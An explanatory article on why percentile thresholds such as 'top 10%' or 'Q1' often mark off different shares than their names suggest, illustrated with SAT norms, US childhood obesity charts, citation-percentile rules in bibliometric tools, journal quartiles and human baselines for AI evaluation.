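# Do "top 10%" thresholds mean the top 10%? Percentile cut-offs in research assessment and in AI capability levels

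## What a percentile cut-off says, and how it can come to say something else

A percentile cut-off divides a group at a stated fraction of its members. "Top 10%", "upper quartile" and "above the median" are all examples. Universities use these cut-offs to choose applicants, doctors to judge a child's weight, and research funders to identify highly cited papers. More recently, AI researchers have adopted the same wording to describe how models do on exams and in contests against people, and to define levels of machine ability.

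The nominal fraction is the share stated in the wording, such as 10% for "top 10%". The actual fraction is the measured share of the group that lies at or beyond the cut-off. The two often differ, sometimes by mistake and sometimes because scores bunch together. In the official measurement of childhood obesity in the United States, statisticians set out to measure this difference.

### Percentiles, ranks and cut scores

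Suppose that twenty people sit a test and score as follows:

12, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 27, 28, 29, 30, 31, 33, 34, 35, 38, 41

The median is the middle of the list. Here it is 26, halfway between the tenth score and the eleventh, with ten people on each side. The quartiles cut the list into four groups of five, at 20.5, 26 and 32. Percentiles extend the idea to any percentage. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a US professional body, defines a percentile in its glossary as the score "below which a given percentage of scores for a specified population occurs". Eighteen of the twenty people score below 38, so 38 is the 90th percentile of this list. (36 or 37 would do as well, since nobody scored either.)

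A percentile rank is the reverse of a percentile, converting a score to a percentage. The person with 38 points has a percentile rank of 90. A cut score is a point on the scale at or above which results are treated differently. A cut score of 38 selects two of the twenty people, the top 10%. The "specified population" in NCME's definition is the reference group, the set of people, papers, journals or models used to compute the percentile.

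Definitions of percentile rank differ in how they treat equal scores. NCME counts only the scores below a given one, while College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*, the official table of ranks for the US university admission test, counts scores equal to or lower. By College Board's rule, the person with 35 points also has a percentile rank of 90, although 15% of people scored 35 or more. The choice hardly matters on a long list of distinct scores, but it does on a short list or one with many equal scores. In *What is a percentile rank?*, Downey works through a class of 48 in which eight people scored 14. Their rank is 37.5 counting only lower scores, 54.2 counting equal scores too, and 45.8 counting half of the equal scores. Downey prefers the "equal or lower" rule, mainly because most software uses it. The formula also affects ranks in citation analysis. Bornmann,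 Leydesdorff and Mutz (2012), in *The use of percentiles and percentile rank classes*, show that the middle paper of 41 can rank at 48.78, 50 or 51.22 depending on the formula.

A percentile can also be used in two ways. It can define a threshold, as when a prize goes to the best 10% of candidates each year, whatever they score. Or it can describe a fixed score, as when the pass mark is 38, which was the 90th percentile when the first twenty people sat the test. In that first year, the same two people would win the prize and pass the test, so the results would not show which rule was being used.

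Suppose the next year's twenty candidates are better taught, and each scores 4 points more than their counterpart the year before. The prize still goes to two people, so its cut score rises from 38 to 42. The pass mark stays at 38, and four people now reach it. That mark is still the 90th percentile of last year's candidates, but the top 20% of this year's candidates reach it.

### The fraction beyond the cut

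The general case takes one line. Write F(x) for the share of the reference group that scores below x, and G(x) for the share of some other group that scores below x. The 90th percentile of the reference group is the score q at which F(q) = 0.90. Apply q to the other group, and the actual fraction is

1 − G(q), which is the same as 1 − G(F⁻¹(0.90)),

where F⁻¹ turns a percentage back into a score. If the two groups have the same distribution of scores, the answer is 10%. If they do not, it can be anything from 0 to 100%.

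Statisticians call the function inside this expression the relative distribution. Soares, Rodrigues and Delgado (2018), in *Measure of gap and inequalities in basic education students proficiencies*, take it from Handcock and Morris (1998) and use it to compare the mathematics results of Brazilian fifth-year pupils with a reference distribution meant to represent where pupils should be. If the two distributions are identical, the graph of the function is a straight line at 45 degrees. Where the graph departs from that line, a percentile of the reference distribution marks off a different share of the pupils.

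If scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the 90th percentile of the first group lies 1.28 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above its mean. If the second group has the same spread but a mean half a standard deviation higher, the old cut score is only 0.78 standard deviations above the new mean, and 21.7% of the group scores above it. That share is 38.9% if the mean is a full standard deviation higher, and 3.7% if it is half a standard deviation lower.

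| Nominal fraction | Actual fraction after a rise of half a standard deviation | After a rise of a full standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 25% | 43.1% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 21.7% | 38.9% |
| 5% | 12.6% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |

A shift in the mean distorts the most exclusive cut-offs most, in proportion. If the second group's mean is one standard deviation higher than the reference group's, the share above the reference median is multiplied by 1.7 and the share in the "top 1%" by nine. A difference in spread can also distort the shares, even when the means are equal. If the second group has the same mean and a spread 1.5 times as large, 19.6% of it lies beyond the reference group's 90th percentile.

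The same performance can also fall in a different percentile depending on who is in the comparison group. If only the best third of a population takes a test, the top 10% of test-takers are a tenth of that third, or the top 3.3% of the population. The population's own top 10% make up 30% of the test-takers.

The SAT is a milder, real example. College Board gives every score two percentile ranks. One comes from a study weighted to represent all US students in the last two years of high school, whether or not they usually take the test, and the other from the actual scores of students who graduated in the past three school years. A total score of 1290 ranks at 90 among all students and 84 among test-takers. A student needs 1360 to reach 90 among test-takers, and that score ranks at 95 among all students. "The 90th percentile on the SAT" can therefore mean 1290 or 1360, depending on the comparison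 group.

The test-takers include a larger share of weak results than the national group, as well as a larger share of strong ones. Lower down the table, a score of 800 has a percentile rank of 14 nationally and 17 among test-takers. The test-taker ranks are what NCME calls "user norms", which describe whoever happened to take a test in some period and do not represent any well-defined population.

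Comparisons between AI models and people involve the same choice. They use a human baseline, which is the recorded performance of a sample of people on the test given to the model. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that claims of "human level" depend on that sample, which in practice is often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers. They want to measure models against the whole world population instead, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On most academic tasks, a model giving the same answers would presumably rank higher against the world population than against those adults.

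### Frozen and moving reference groups

In the United States, a child counts as having obesity if their body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is at or above the 95th percentile on growth charts for their age and sex. Read literally, that is the heaviest 5% of children. But *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Children and Adolescents* (Noiman, Fryar and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 21.1% for the period from August 2021 to August 2023.

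The explanation is that the charts are based on old data. The CDC, the US public health agency, published them in 2000 using five national surveys from between 1963 and 1994. But for most children, the BMI data run only from 1963 to 1980, according to the CDC. The agency deliberately left out the weights of children aged six and over from the 1988–1994 survey. Those children were heavier than earlier ones, so including them would have raised the 95th percentile, and fewer children would have counted as having obesity.

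This is a frozen reference group, meaning that someone measures it once, at a stated date, and keeps the cut scores afterwards. The survey results fit the formula. Noiman and colleagues report that 5.2% of children were at or above the 95th percentile in 1971–1974, which is within the period the charts describe, and 5.5% in 1976–1980. The share was 10.0% in 1988–1994 and 13.9% in 1999–2000, so it was already nearly three times the nominal 5% when the charts came out.

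The rise is visible because the reference group is fixed. If the agency measured a new group for each survey, the fraction above the cut-off would always be 5%. But "95th percentile" now refers to a fixed line on a chart, and the fraction of today's children above that line is four times what the name suggests.

A frozen group is also less useful at its upper extreme. The original charts stop at the 97th percentile because few children in the old surveys were heavier than that, and the CDC has had to build extra percentiles for very high values from data on children with obesity, some of it as recent as 2016. The threshold for severe obesity is 120% of the BMI at the 95th percentile, rather than a percentile in the ordinary sense. The distribution has also stretched, not just shifted. In the latest survey, 36.2% of children were at or above the charts' 85th percentile. On the bell-curve model,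 a uniform rise of about 0.68 standard deviations would produce that figure, but it would take about 0.84 to put 21.1% beyond the 95th. BMI has risen more among the heaviest children than among the rest, so no single correction would restore all the percentiles.

By contrast, when the comparison group changes over time, the top 10% remains 10% of the group, apart from ties, but the score needed to reach it may be much higher or lower than it was last year. The faster the group changes, the less informative a rank is a year later. Romero and colleagues object to ranking AI models against other AI models for this reason, calling that comparison group "very volatile given the pace of progress in AI".

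### Position in a group, or a task done

All of these thresholds are norm-referenced, meaning they express a result as a position in a group. A criterion-referenced threshold is instead defined by what the person or system can do. The education researcher James Popham recounts the history of this distinction in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). The psychologist Robert Glaser had tested bomber crews in the Second World War, when the air force had a limited number of places to fill and needed to rank trainees. He later worked on teaching materials that brought nearly every student close to full marks. Ranking those students was pointless, so in 1963 he proposed comparing each score with a described body of skill or knowledge instead.

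Popham's example is a spelling test on a sample of 250 hard words. A student who gets 90% right is estimated to have mastered 90% of the list. The same student might be at the 30th, the 78th or the 98th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spells. Popham insists that the label applies to the interpretation of the score. A single test can support both interpretations, and a school district that has checked mastery for years can add a table of percentile ranks without changing a question.

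A frozen percentile is harder to classify. The obesity line began as a position in a group and now works as a fixed BMI value. NCME's glossary lists comparison with a cut score among the criterion-referenced interpretations, so the obesity line would seem to qualify. Popham would not accept that, because Popham defines a criterion as a described domain of skill, not merely a fixed level. Popham's view is more useful for judging thresholds, because fixing a cut score stops it from drifting but does not tell anyone what a person who reaches it can do. Unlike "can spell these 250 words", "spells better than 90% of people" means different things depending on the group and the date.

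### Where the gap comes from

In research assessment and in AI evaluation, six causes account for most of the distance between nominal and actual fractions:

- Ties, meaning equal scores at the edge of the class, leave no cut score that yields the right share, and in the set of 41 papers that Bornmann and colleagues examine, the "10%" class takes in 15%.
- Mismatched units arise when someone ranks one thing and counts another, for instance by choosing the top quarter of journals and then counting papers, of which those journals may publish half.
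- The choice of group gives one result several ranks, as with the SAT.
- A change in the group moves people across a cut score that has stayed still, as with the growth charts.
- Small samples make the cut score itself a matter of luck, since the 90th percentile of twenty people depends on the best two or three of them.
- Combined conditions shrink the fraction, so that a demand for a top-10% result on each of two tests admits 10% of people if the same people lead on both, and only 1% if the results are unrelated.

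## The top 10% most cited papers

Universities, funders and rankings often measure research by the share of papers in the "top 10% most cited". The reference group is a set of comparable papers, and the cut score is a number of citations. A university with an average record should have 10% of its papers in this class, so 15% looks strong and 5% weak. This reading assumes that the class contains 10% of the world's papers. Whether it does depends on how the analyst handles ties, fields and the contents of the database.

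### Skewed counts and many ties

Most papers receive few citations or none, while a small number receive hundreds or thousands, so an average can depend on a single paper. Bornmann and colleagues mention the University of Göttingen, which came second on average citation impact in the 2011/2012 Leiden Ranking of universities, largely because of one extremely highly cited publication. In a top-10% count, that publication counts as one paper, however many citations it has.

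The skew also produces ties, because citation counts are whole numbers and thousands of papers share the same few low counts. Ties are more common in small sets of papers and soon after publication, when citations have had little time to accumulate.

To build a top-10% class, an analyst first groups papers by field and year, and often by document type. Older papers have had longer to gather citations, and authors cite more in some fields than in others. The analyst then finds the citation count at the 90th percentile of each group and uses it as that group's cut score. A university's result is the share of its papers that pass the cut score for their group.

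Whether a paper counts as top 10% can depend on the field it is compared with. In a sample from REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research, a 2017 review article with 65 citations appears in seven subject categories, where the cut scores for the top 10% range from 50 citations in biology to 70 in haematology. The review is in the top 10% in five of these categories, including virology, where the cut score is exactly 65. In haematology and immunology, it is only in the top 25%.

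### Five papers above the cut and ten on it

The review's position in virology raises the question of how to treat papers exactly at the threshold. In *On the calculation of percentile-based bibliometric indicators*, Waltman and Schreiber (2012) use a field of 105 papers in which 5 have 20 citations each, 10 have 10 each, and 90 have none. The top 10% would be 10.5 papers, but a cut score of 10 citations includes 15 papers (14.29%), and any higher score includes at most 5 (4.76%).

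Both answers were in use at the time. The SCImago Institutions Rankings used a class of at least 10% of a field's papers, which gives 14.29% here. The US National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators* used a class of at most 10%, which gives 4.76%. Either rule can distort comparisons between fields. If the class holds 12% of the papers in one field and 8% in another, a university that specialises in the first has an unearned advantage.

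For a number of years, CWTS, the research centre at Leiden University that produces the Leiden Ranking, corrected for this by scaling. In the example, its rule gives a cut score of 10 citations. That counts 1.429 times as many papers as it should, so every result is multiplied by 0.7. This makes the total correct, but a research group's result can change even when nothing about its own papers does. Suppose a group has nine uncited papers and one with 20 citations. After scaling, 7% of its papers are in the top 10%. If two of the ten tied papers, neither of them by this group, then gain one citation each, the cut score that comes closest to 10% becomes 11 citations, which only seven papers reach. The scaling factor becomes 1.5, and the group's result rises to 15%.

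Waltman and Schreiber solve this by counting each tied paper as a fraction. The class has room for 10.5 papers, exactly 10% of the field. The five most cited papers take five places and the ten tied papers share the other 5.5, so each tied paper counts as 0.55 of a top-10% paper. Under this rule, the research group scores 10% both before and after the two extra citations. The change affects only groups with papers at the threshold, because the weight of a paper with 10 citations falls from 0.55 to 0.44.

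The general rule needs two numbers for each citation count: *a*, the share of the field with fewer citations, and *b*, the share with that many or fewer. Papers with this count occupy the stretch of the ranking from *a* to *b*. If *b* is above 0.9, each of them gets the weight

(*b* − max(*a*, 0.9)) / (*b* − *a*),

and otherwise it gets zero. For the ten tied papers, *a* is 90/105 and *b* is 100/105, which gives 0.55. The stretches for all the citation counts cover the range from 0 to 1 without gaps or overlaps, so the parts above 0.9 always add up to 0.1. The class therefore contains 10% of any field, whatever its citations look like.

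The drawback is that some papers are neither in the top 10% nor outside it. Bornmann and colleagues point out that this rules out analysing single papers with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. They list other ways to deal with ties, such as discarding the tied papers, dividing citations by page count, or ranking papers from more prestigious journals first, as SCImago did. This last option separates most tied papers, but it makes a measure of how often other researchers cite a paper depend partly on the journal's reputation.

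### The size of the error

Real fields are much larger than 105 papers. Waltman and Schreiber took the articles published in 1999 in seven fields of Web of Science, a large citation database, and counted their citations up to the end of 2003. The last column of the table is 100% minus the share below the cut score.

| Field | Papers | Cut score (citations) | Above it | Exactly on it | On or above it |
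|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry and molecular biology | 42,749 | 39 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Cardiac and cardiovascular systems | 10,885 | 29 | 9.8% | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| Analytical chemistry | 13,675 | 17 | 9.9% | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| Economics | 7,580 | 9 | 9.8% | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| Mathematics | 12,680 | 5 | 9.6% | 3.6% | 13.1% |
| Applied physics | 26,562 | 14 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| Surgery | 21,288 | 15 | 10.0% | 1.1% | 11.1% |

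Excluding papers tied at the cut score leaves between 9.6% and 10.0% of papers in the class, which is close enough for most purposes. Including them all raises the share to at most 11.4% in every field except mathematics, where the cut score is only five citations and the share reaches 13.1%. In mathematics, the 90th percentile happened to fall near the upper end of the tied group, so excluding that group still left the class close to 10%. If it had fallen near the lower end, excluding the group would have reduced the class to about 6.5%.

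In small sets, the choice of rule can affect results more than real differences in performance do. In Bornmann and colleagues' set of 41 papers, leaving out the tied papers shrinks the "10%" class from 15% to 5% of the papers. Some analysts use a single journal as the reference group, which can easily produce a set this small.

A university's result is uncertain too. CWTS's *Indicators* (2025), the methods page for the Open Edition of the Leiden Ranking, gives the example of a university with 15.3% of its papers in the top 10%. Modest changes in the set of papers could shift that figure to anywhere between 14.1% and 16.5%. In most of the seven fields, the error from ties is no larger than this uncertainty. The uncertainty is greater for individual researchers, and Clarivate's *Percentage of Documents in the Top 1%* advises "a great deal of caution" with both the top-1% and top-10% figures.

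### Who uses which rule

CWTS adopted the fractional rule in the 2011/2012 edition of the Leiden Ranking. The methods page for the 2025 edition still refers readers to Waltman and Schreiber for the calculation. The Open Edition uses an algorithm to group papers into about 4,500 fields by their citation links. Such narrow fields allow closer comparisons, but they contain fewer papers, so ties matter more and the fractional rule is more useful.

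InCites, Clarivate's tool for analysing Web of Science data, compares each paper with others of the same subject category, year and document type. According to Clarivate's *Normalized Indicators*, tied papers all receive the lowest rank in their group. In the field of 105 papers, this puts the ten tied papers at the 86.7th percentile, outside the top 10%.

Another InCites rule works in the opposite direction by giving a paper in several categories its best percentile. Suppose two categories have 1,000 papers each, including 200 that belong to both, and each category has 100 top-10% papers. If ten papers are in the top 10% of both, the two categories together have 190 different top-10% papers among 1,800, or 10.6%, although each category's own share is exactly 10%.

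SciVal, a competing tool from the publisher Elsevier, includes every paper that reaches the cut score, even if the class then exceeds 10%. Its standard version also uses only one cut score per year for all of Scopus, Elsevier's citation database.

| Tool | Papers compared | Papers on the cut score | Class size in the 105-paper example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Ranking | Same field and year | Count as a fraction | 10% |
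| InCites | Same category, year and document type | Stay out | 4.76% |
| SciVal, standard version | All Scopus papers from the same year | Come in | 14.29% |

Even when the rule for calculating percentiles is published, the results may not be as expected. OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, publishes citation percentiles. De Zwaan (2025), in *Issues with OA FWCI and citation percentiles*, tried to reproduce them for one subfield and found that two articles with one citation each had percentiles of 76 and 58. Samuel Mok of the University of Twente, who had read the code, replied that two such articles should have the same percentile and that the difference was probably a bug.

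### One cut score for several fields

SciVal's shared cut score can cause a larger gap than ties do. Macquarie University's library guide *Research Impact Metrics* includes a sample sentence for researchers to adapt. Its imaginary researcher has 17.5% of their papers in the top 10%, compared with a "13.2% worldwide average for experimental and cognitive psychology". A field's world average can exceed 10% if its papers are ranked against those of every other field.

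For example, among the seven fields above, a mathematics paper needed 5 citations to reach its field's 90th percentile and a biochemistry paper needed 39. A shared cut score of 15 would select about 10% of surgery papers, but far fewer than 10% of mathematics papers and far more than 10% of biochemistry papers. It would still select about 10% of the whole database, so fields above 10% would be offset by fields below it. If the fields at 13.2% published a fifth of all papers, the remaining fields would average 9.2%.

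Field-Weighted Citation Impact divides a paper's citations by the number expected for papers of the same field, type and year. Elsevier's *What is Field-weighted Citation Impact (FWCI)* (2026) explains that a paper can score below 1, meaning it has fewer citations than expected, and still rank in a high percentile of Scopus as a whole.

SciVal also has a field-weighted version of its top-10% count, which Elsevier describes as ranking papers against similar ones in the same field. In practice, according to librarians at the University of Groningen, SciVal calculates each paper's citation ratio and merges the subject areas before it computes the percentiles. The librarians are summarising an analysis by Marianne Gauffriau and Yrjö Leino on the blog The Bibliomagician.

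Dividing citations by the expected number gives fields the same average, but not the same share of highly cited papers. Suppose two fields have 1,000 papers each and both average 10 citations. In the first, 150 papers have at least 30 citations. In the second, a few famous papers have most of the citations and only 50 papers reach 30. On the merged list, 200 of the 2,000 papers have a ratio of 3 or more. They are the top 10%, but they include 15% of the first field's papers and 5% of the second's.

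Macquarie University does not specify which version of the count produced the 13.2%. The standard version is the more likely explanation, because it does not correct for any of the differences in citation habits between fields. The Groningen librarians report that merging the ratios makes little difference in large datasets and matters mainly for small ones that span several fields. Ties probably explain little of the gap, since even in economics, where the cut-off was only nine citations, just 1.6% of papers had exactly nine.

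The sample sentence makes the right comparison, whichever version it was. The researcher seems to have 1.75 times the usual share of top papers if the baseline is the nominal 10%, but the ratio is 1.33 when the baseline is the field's actual share.

### When the database grows

A citation database is a reference group that changes as its owners add journals. These additions can change a university's result even if researchers cite the university's papers just as often as before.

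Suppose that a database has 10,000 papers in a field, 100 of them from one university. Twelve of the university's papers are in the top 10%, and another six are in the next 5%. The database then adds journals containing 5,000 papers that almost nobody cites, which expands the top 10% from 1,000 papers to 1,500. None of the new papers is cited enough to qualify, so the extra 500 places go to original papers that ranked just below the cut-off. The top 10% now contains 15% of the original papers, and the university has 18 papers in it instead of 12.

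What happens to the university's percentage depends on how many of the added papers are its own.

| | University's papers | In the top 10% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the additions | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| After, with none of the new papers | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| After, with 50 of the new papers | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| After, with 100 of the new papers | 200 | 18 | 9% |

The university neither gains nor loses if its output in the database grows by half, as the whole field's did. A university that publishes only in long-established international journals gains, while one whose researchers also write for the newly added journals can lose. In practice the effect is more complicated, because the new papers also cite some older papers and not others, which changes the older papers' citation counts unevenly.

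Denmark's results show how hard it is to detect this effect. Aarhus University's *The scientific impact of Danish research 1980–2020* reports that papers with Danish authors made up 0.71% of all papers in the database in 2009–2011 and 1.02% of the 10% most cited. By 2018–2020, their share of all papers rose to 0.77%, while their share of the most cited fell to 1%. If the most cited group contained exactly 10% of papers in both periods, the proportion of Danish papers that were in it fell from about 14.4% to 13.0%. Weaker Danish research, stronger research elsewhere or a change in the journals covered could each have caused that fall, and these totals are not enough to tell these causes apart.

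The Leiden Ranking limits the problem by restricting the reference group. CWTS computes top-10% shares only for "core" publications, which are English-language papers in international journals with enough references to other core journals. The Traditional Edition (CWTS, *Indicators*, 2025) therefore leaves out about one-sixth of Web of Science publications, though CWTS stresses that these may still have scientific value. When the Open Edition added non-core publications in October 2025, it kept them out of the top-10% calculation (CWTS, *Updates and corrections*), so they did not lower the cut scores.

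InCites has a similar filter. According to City University of Hong Kong's *Benchmarking Excellence*, InCites' top-1% and top-10% figures leave out the Emerging Sources Citation Index, a section of Web of Science. SciVal's standard version uses all of Scopus. Elsevier warns that SciVal percentiles can change when documents enter or leave the comparison set, so an older figure may not match today's. A university that quotes its top-10% share needs to name the tool and the date.

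### Percentages instead of a class

Even when the top 10% class contains exactly 10% of papers, counting only the papers in that class loses information. A researcher whose papers all rank at the 85th percentile of their fields gets the same count, zero, as one whose papers all rank at the 15th.

Alternatively, an analyst can give each paper a cumulative percentage, which is its percentile rank within its field and year, instead of classifying it as in or out of the top 10%. In the field of 105 papers, a paper with 10 citations gets 85.7% if the analyst counts only papers with fewer citations, and 95.2% if the analyst also counts papers with the same number. Both percentages are literally true. The analyst can then average the percentages over all of a researcher's or university's papers.

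Waltman and Schreiber proved that their rule gives every field as a whole the same result, but these averages differ between fields. The average for the 105 papers is 12.7 by the first version and 87.3 by the second, because 90 papers are tied at zero citations. A field with fewer ties would average close to 50 by either version. Comparing universities that work in different fields therefore brings back the bias that the fractional rule removed. Taking the midpoint of the two versions, as percentile ranks do when they count half of the equal scores, makes every field's average 50, but a paper's number is then no longer the share of papers it has more citations than.

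There are also practical drawbacks. Because of ties, the 90th percentile may not correspond exactly to any citation count, so anyone who needs one has to estimate it from the counts on either side. A paper in several categories has several percentages, which the analyst has to combine, for instance by giving larger categories more weight. An average percentile can also hide top-10% papers. Ten papers at the 60th percentile have the same average as five at the 99th and five at the 21st, but only the second set contains top-10% papers.

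## Journal quartiles and medians in research assessment

A paper needs several years to collect enough citations for a reliable percentile, so many assessors look at its journal instead. They rank the journals in a field, divide the list into quartiles, and give credit for papers in first-quartile (Q1) journals. Q1 journals usually publish far more than a quarter of a field's papers, so being published in one doesn't mean a paper is in the top 25%.

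In *On some properties of medians, percentiles, baselines, and thresholds*, Pislyakov (2022) found that in many cases medians, quartiles and percentiles do not mark off the shares they name in real citation data. Medians and quartiles can easily miss those shares when analysts rank journals and then count papers. Pislyakov also found that world baselines (the averages against which analysts compare a university or country) do not equal one. Whole-number thresholds treat fields unequally, as with the mathematics papers tied at five citations.

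### Journals ranked, papers counted

The usual ranking uses the journal impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent papers receive in a year. Clarivate calculates it by counting one year's citations to whatever the journal published in the previous two years, and dividing by the number of articles and reviews from those two years. Its Journal Citation Reports rank the journals in each subject category by impact factor. A journal is in Q1 if its rank divided by the number of journals in the category is at most 0.25, in Q2 if the result is above 0.25 but at most 0.5, and so on.

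Suppose a field has four journals.

| Journal | Impact factor | Papers a year | Quartile | Share of the field's papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 500 | Q1 | 50% |
| B | 3 | 250 | Q2 | 25% |
| C | 2 | 150 | Q3 | 15% |
| D | 1 | 100 | Q4 | 10% |

Each quartile contains a quarter of the journals, but Q1 contains half of the papers. The two journals above the median publish 75% of the papers. A researcher with 40% of their papers in Q1 is above the nominal 25% but below the field's average of 50%. If journal A published 100 papers and journal D published 500, Q1 would contain only 10% of the papers.

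The share of a field's papers that appear in Q1 journals is the share of its journals in Q1 multiplied by the ratio of the average number of papers in a Q1 journal to the average across all the field's journals. Here that is 25% × 500/250, or 50%. Q1 journals contain 25% of the papers only if their average size matches the field's.

### How many papers are in Q1

Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero (2019), in *Comparison of the share of documents and citations from different quartile journals*, found that the best journals tend to be large, even though they reject more of what they receive. They counted everything that the journals in each quartile published in 2015 in the 25 largest science categories in Web of Science, about a million documents in all. The figures below are averages over the 25 categories.

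| Quartile | Documents per journal | Share of all documents | Share of articles and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 663 | 45.7% | 38.4% |
| Q2 | 313 | 25.6% | 27.5% |
| Q3 | 207 | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Q4 | 139 | 11.5% | 14.1% |

One proposed explanation is that researchers are under pressure to publish in journals with high impact factors. These journals receive so many manuscripts that they publish more papers than others, even with lower acceptance rates.

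The two right-hand columns differ because Q1 journals publish many conference abstracts, which make up 25.1% of their documents, compared with 2.3% in Q4. In gastroenterology, Q1 journals publish 60.3% of all documents but 30.2% of articles and reviews. A Q1 share is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of what counts as a paper.

The averages also hide large differences between fields, with Q1's share of articles and reviews ranging from 17.1% in experimental medicine to 88.9% in the multidisciplinary sciences. Two very large journals, *PLOS ONE* and *Scientific Reports*, published more than 70% of the multidisciplinary articles and reviews. The largest journal in experimental medicine is in Q3, which accounts for 40% of that field's articles and reviews.

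Q1 could be defined as the top journals that together publish a quarter of a field's papers, instead of the top quarter of its journals. This works in fields with many small journals, but not in the multidisciplinary sciences, where the largest journal alone published about half of the articles and reviews. All the papers in a journal share its impact factor, so the cut-off can't separate them. A simpler remedy is to keep the quartiles and compare each researcher with the actual share of papers in Q1 in their field. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero point out that an author with half their papers in Q1 is outstanding in a field where the average is 25%, and ordinary in one where it is 50%.

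A country's share of papers in Q1 journals can be above the nominal 25% but below the world average. Madhan, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *Chemistry research in India in a global perspective*, report that 38.6% of India's chemistry papers from 2011 to 2015 appeared in Q1 journals. That is one and a half times the nominal share, but less than three-quarters of the world average in chemistry, which was 53.8%. India ranked 34th among the 42 countries with the most papers. In all of science, about 3.15 million of 7.1 million papers from those years, or 44%, were in Q1 journals. These figures come from InCites.

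If a university has less than 25% of its papers in Q1 journals, comparing it with the nominal 25% baseline understates how far it falls below the worldwide share. *Building Journal Impact Factor Quartile into the Assessment of Academic Performance* (2020) reports that Amasya University in Turkey had 14.3% of its papers in Q1 journals. This is more than half of the nominal share, but only about a third of the actual worldwide share, which was 41.9% in 2018.

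Large journals also make the count unstable, because all of a journal's papers change quartile together. *RSC Advances*, a chemistry journal, was in Q4 in 2011, Q2 in 2012, Q1 in 2013 and 2014, and Q2 again from 2015. Madhan and colleagues calculate that in 2014 it raised India's share of chemistry papers in Q1 by over 6.4 percentage points and China's by more than 3. The worldwide share rose by 1.9 points. An analyst who saw only the national totals might have credited the increases to better research.

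A journal's quartile gives some information about its papers. In the 25 categories, articles and reviews in Q1 journals averaged 19.8 citations within about three years, compared with 8.2 in Q2 journals. But journals just above and just below the line between Q1 and Q2 have almost the same impact factor. *Evaluating research and researchers by the journal impact factor* (2018) estimates how often an assessor who prefers the paper from the higher-ranked journal would choose the less cited of two papers. When the two journals are just either side of the line, the assessor can make this mistake close to half the time, about as often as if they chose at random.

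### Journals in several categories

Many journals belong to more than one subject category and can have a different quartile in each. InCites displays the best one, as it does with a paper's percentiles, so more than a quarter of journals are in Q1, regardless of how many papers each publishes.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect for 8,506 science journals in 2015, in work that Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero summarise. When they gave each journal its best quartile, Q1 contained 27.5% of journals and 45.9% of articles and reviews. With each journal's worst quartile, the shares were 20.3% and 36.4%. If all journals were the same size, the best-quartile rule would raise Q1's share of papers only from 25% to 27.5%. Most of the further rise to 45.9% is due to journal size.

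Kosyakov and Pislyakov (2024), in *I'd like to publish in Q1, but there's no Q1 to be found*, name three reasons why quartiles favour some disciplines over others: the uneven spread of journals across quartiles, the different sizes of journals, and the practice of giving journals in several categories their best quartile. They also looked at SciVal's topic clusters, which are narrower than Clarivate's categories, and found that some have no dedicated Q1 journals and some have no dedicated journals at all.

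A journal's quartile shows only its position among the journals that Clarivate ranked in the same category. Suppose a category has 100 journals, and eight of them specialise in a topic that few other researchers cite. All eight could rank below 25th. The category would still have 25 Q1 journals, but specialists in that topic would have to publish in a more general journal to have a Q1 paper. Rewarding Q1 papers would then encourage them to change their subject, or at least to write for a different audience.

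The same problem affected an Australian system that did not use impact-factor quartiles. For its 2010 research assessment, the Australian Research Council sorted 20,712 journals into four tiers meant to contain 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% of them. According to *An evaluation of the Australian Research Council's journal ranking* (2010), the overall shares were close to those targets, but the shares in some disciplines were far from them. About a quarter of the narrower fields had no journal in the top tier, so researchers in those fields had to publish outside their own field's journals to have a top-tier paper.

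### Averages that are not one

An average can also depend on whether the analyst counts journals or papers. In the 2021 chapter *Bibliometric Indicators in the Clarivate Databases*, Pislyakov uses the small category of andrology as an example. Its seven journals had impact factors of 3.11, 2.86, 2.23, 2.11, 1.84, 1.72 and 0.29 in 2018, an average of 2.02. The category had 1,333 papers with 3,057 citations, an average of 2.29 per paper. The journals at 2.23 and 2.11 are therefore above the average for journals but below the average for papers.

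World baselines have a similar problem. InCites has its own version of Field-Weighted Citation Impact, which divides a paper's citations by the average for similar papers. The world average is supposed to be 1. Pislyakov explains that when a paper belongs to two categories, InCites takes the mean of its two ratios. This alone moves the world average away from 1.

Suppose the world had only three papers. The first belongs to categories A and B and has 6 citations, the second belongs only to A and has 2, and the third belongs only to B and has none. The average is 4 citations in A and 3 in B, so the first paper has ratios of 1.5 and 2, which InCites would average to 1.75. The other two papers get 0.5 and 0. The world average is then 0.75, so a university with a result of 0.9 would be above average. If the first paper had 2 citations and the others 6 each, the world average would be 1.17. These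 averages differ from 1 because the shared paper counts in full towards the average of both categories, but only once in the final result.

Co-authorship makes 1% an unreliable benchmark for the share of a country's papers that are highly cited. Clarivate applies that label to the 1% most cited papers of each field and year, but analysts commonly give every country on a paper full credit for it, and highly cited papers often have many authors. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 papers, the ten highly cited ones each have authors from five countries, and the rest each have authors from one. The countries together get credit for 1,040 papers, of which 50 are highly cited, so the average national share is 4.8%.

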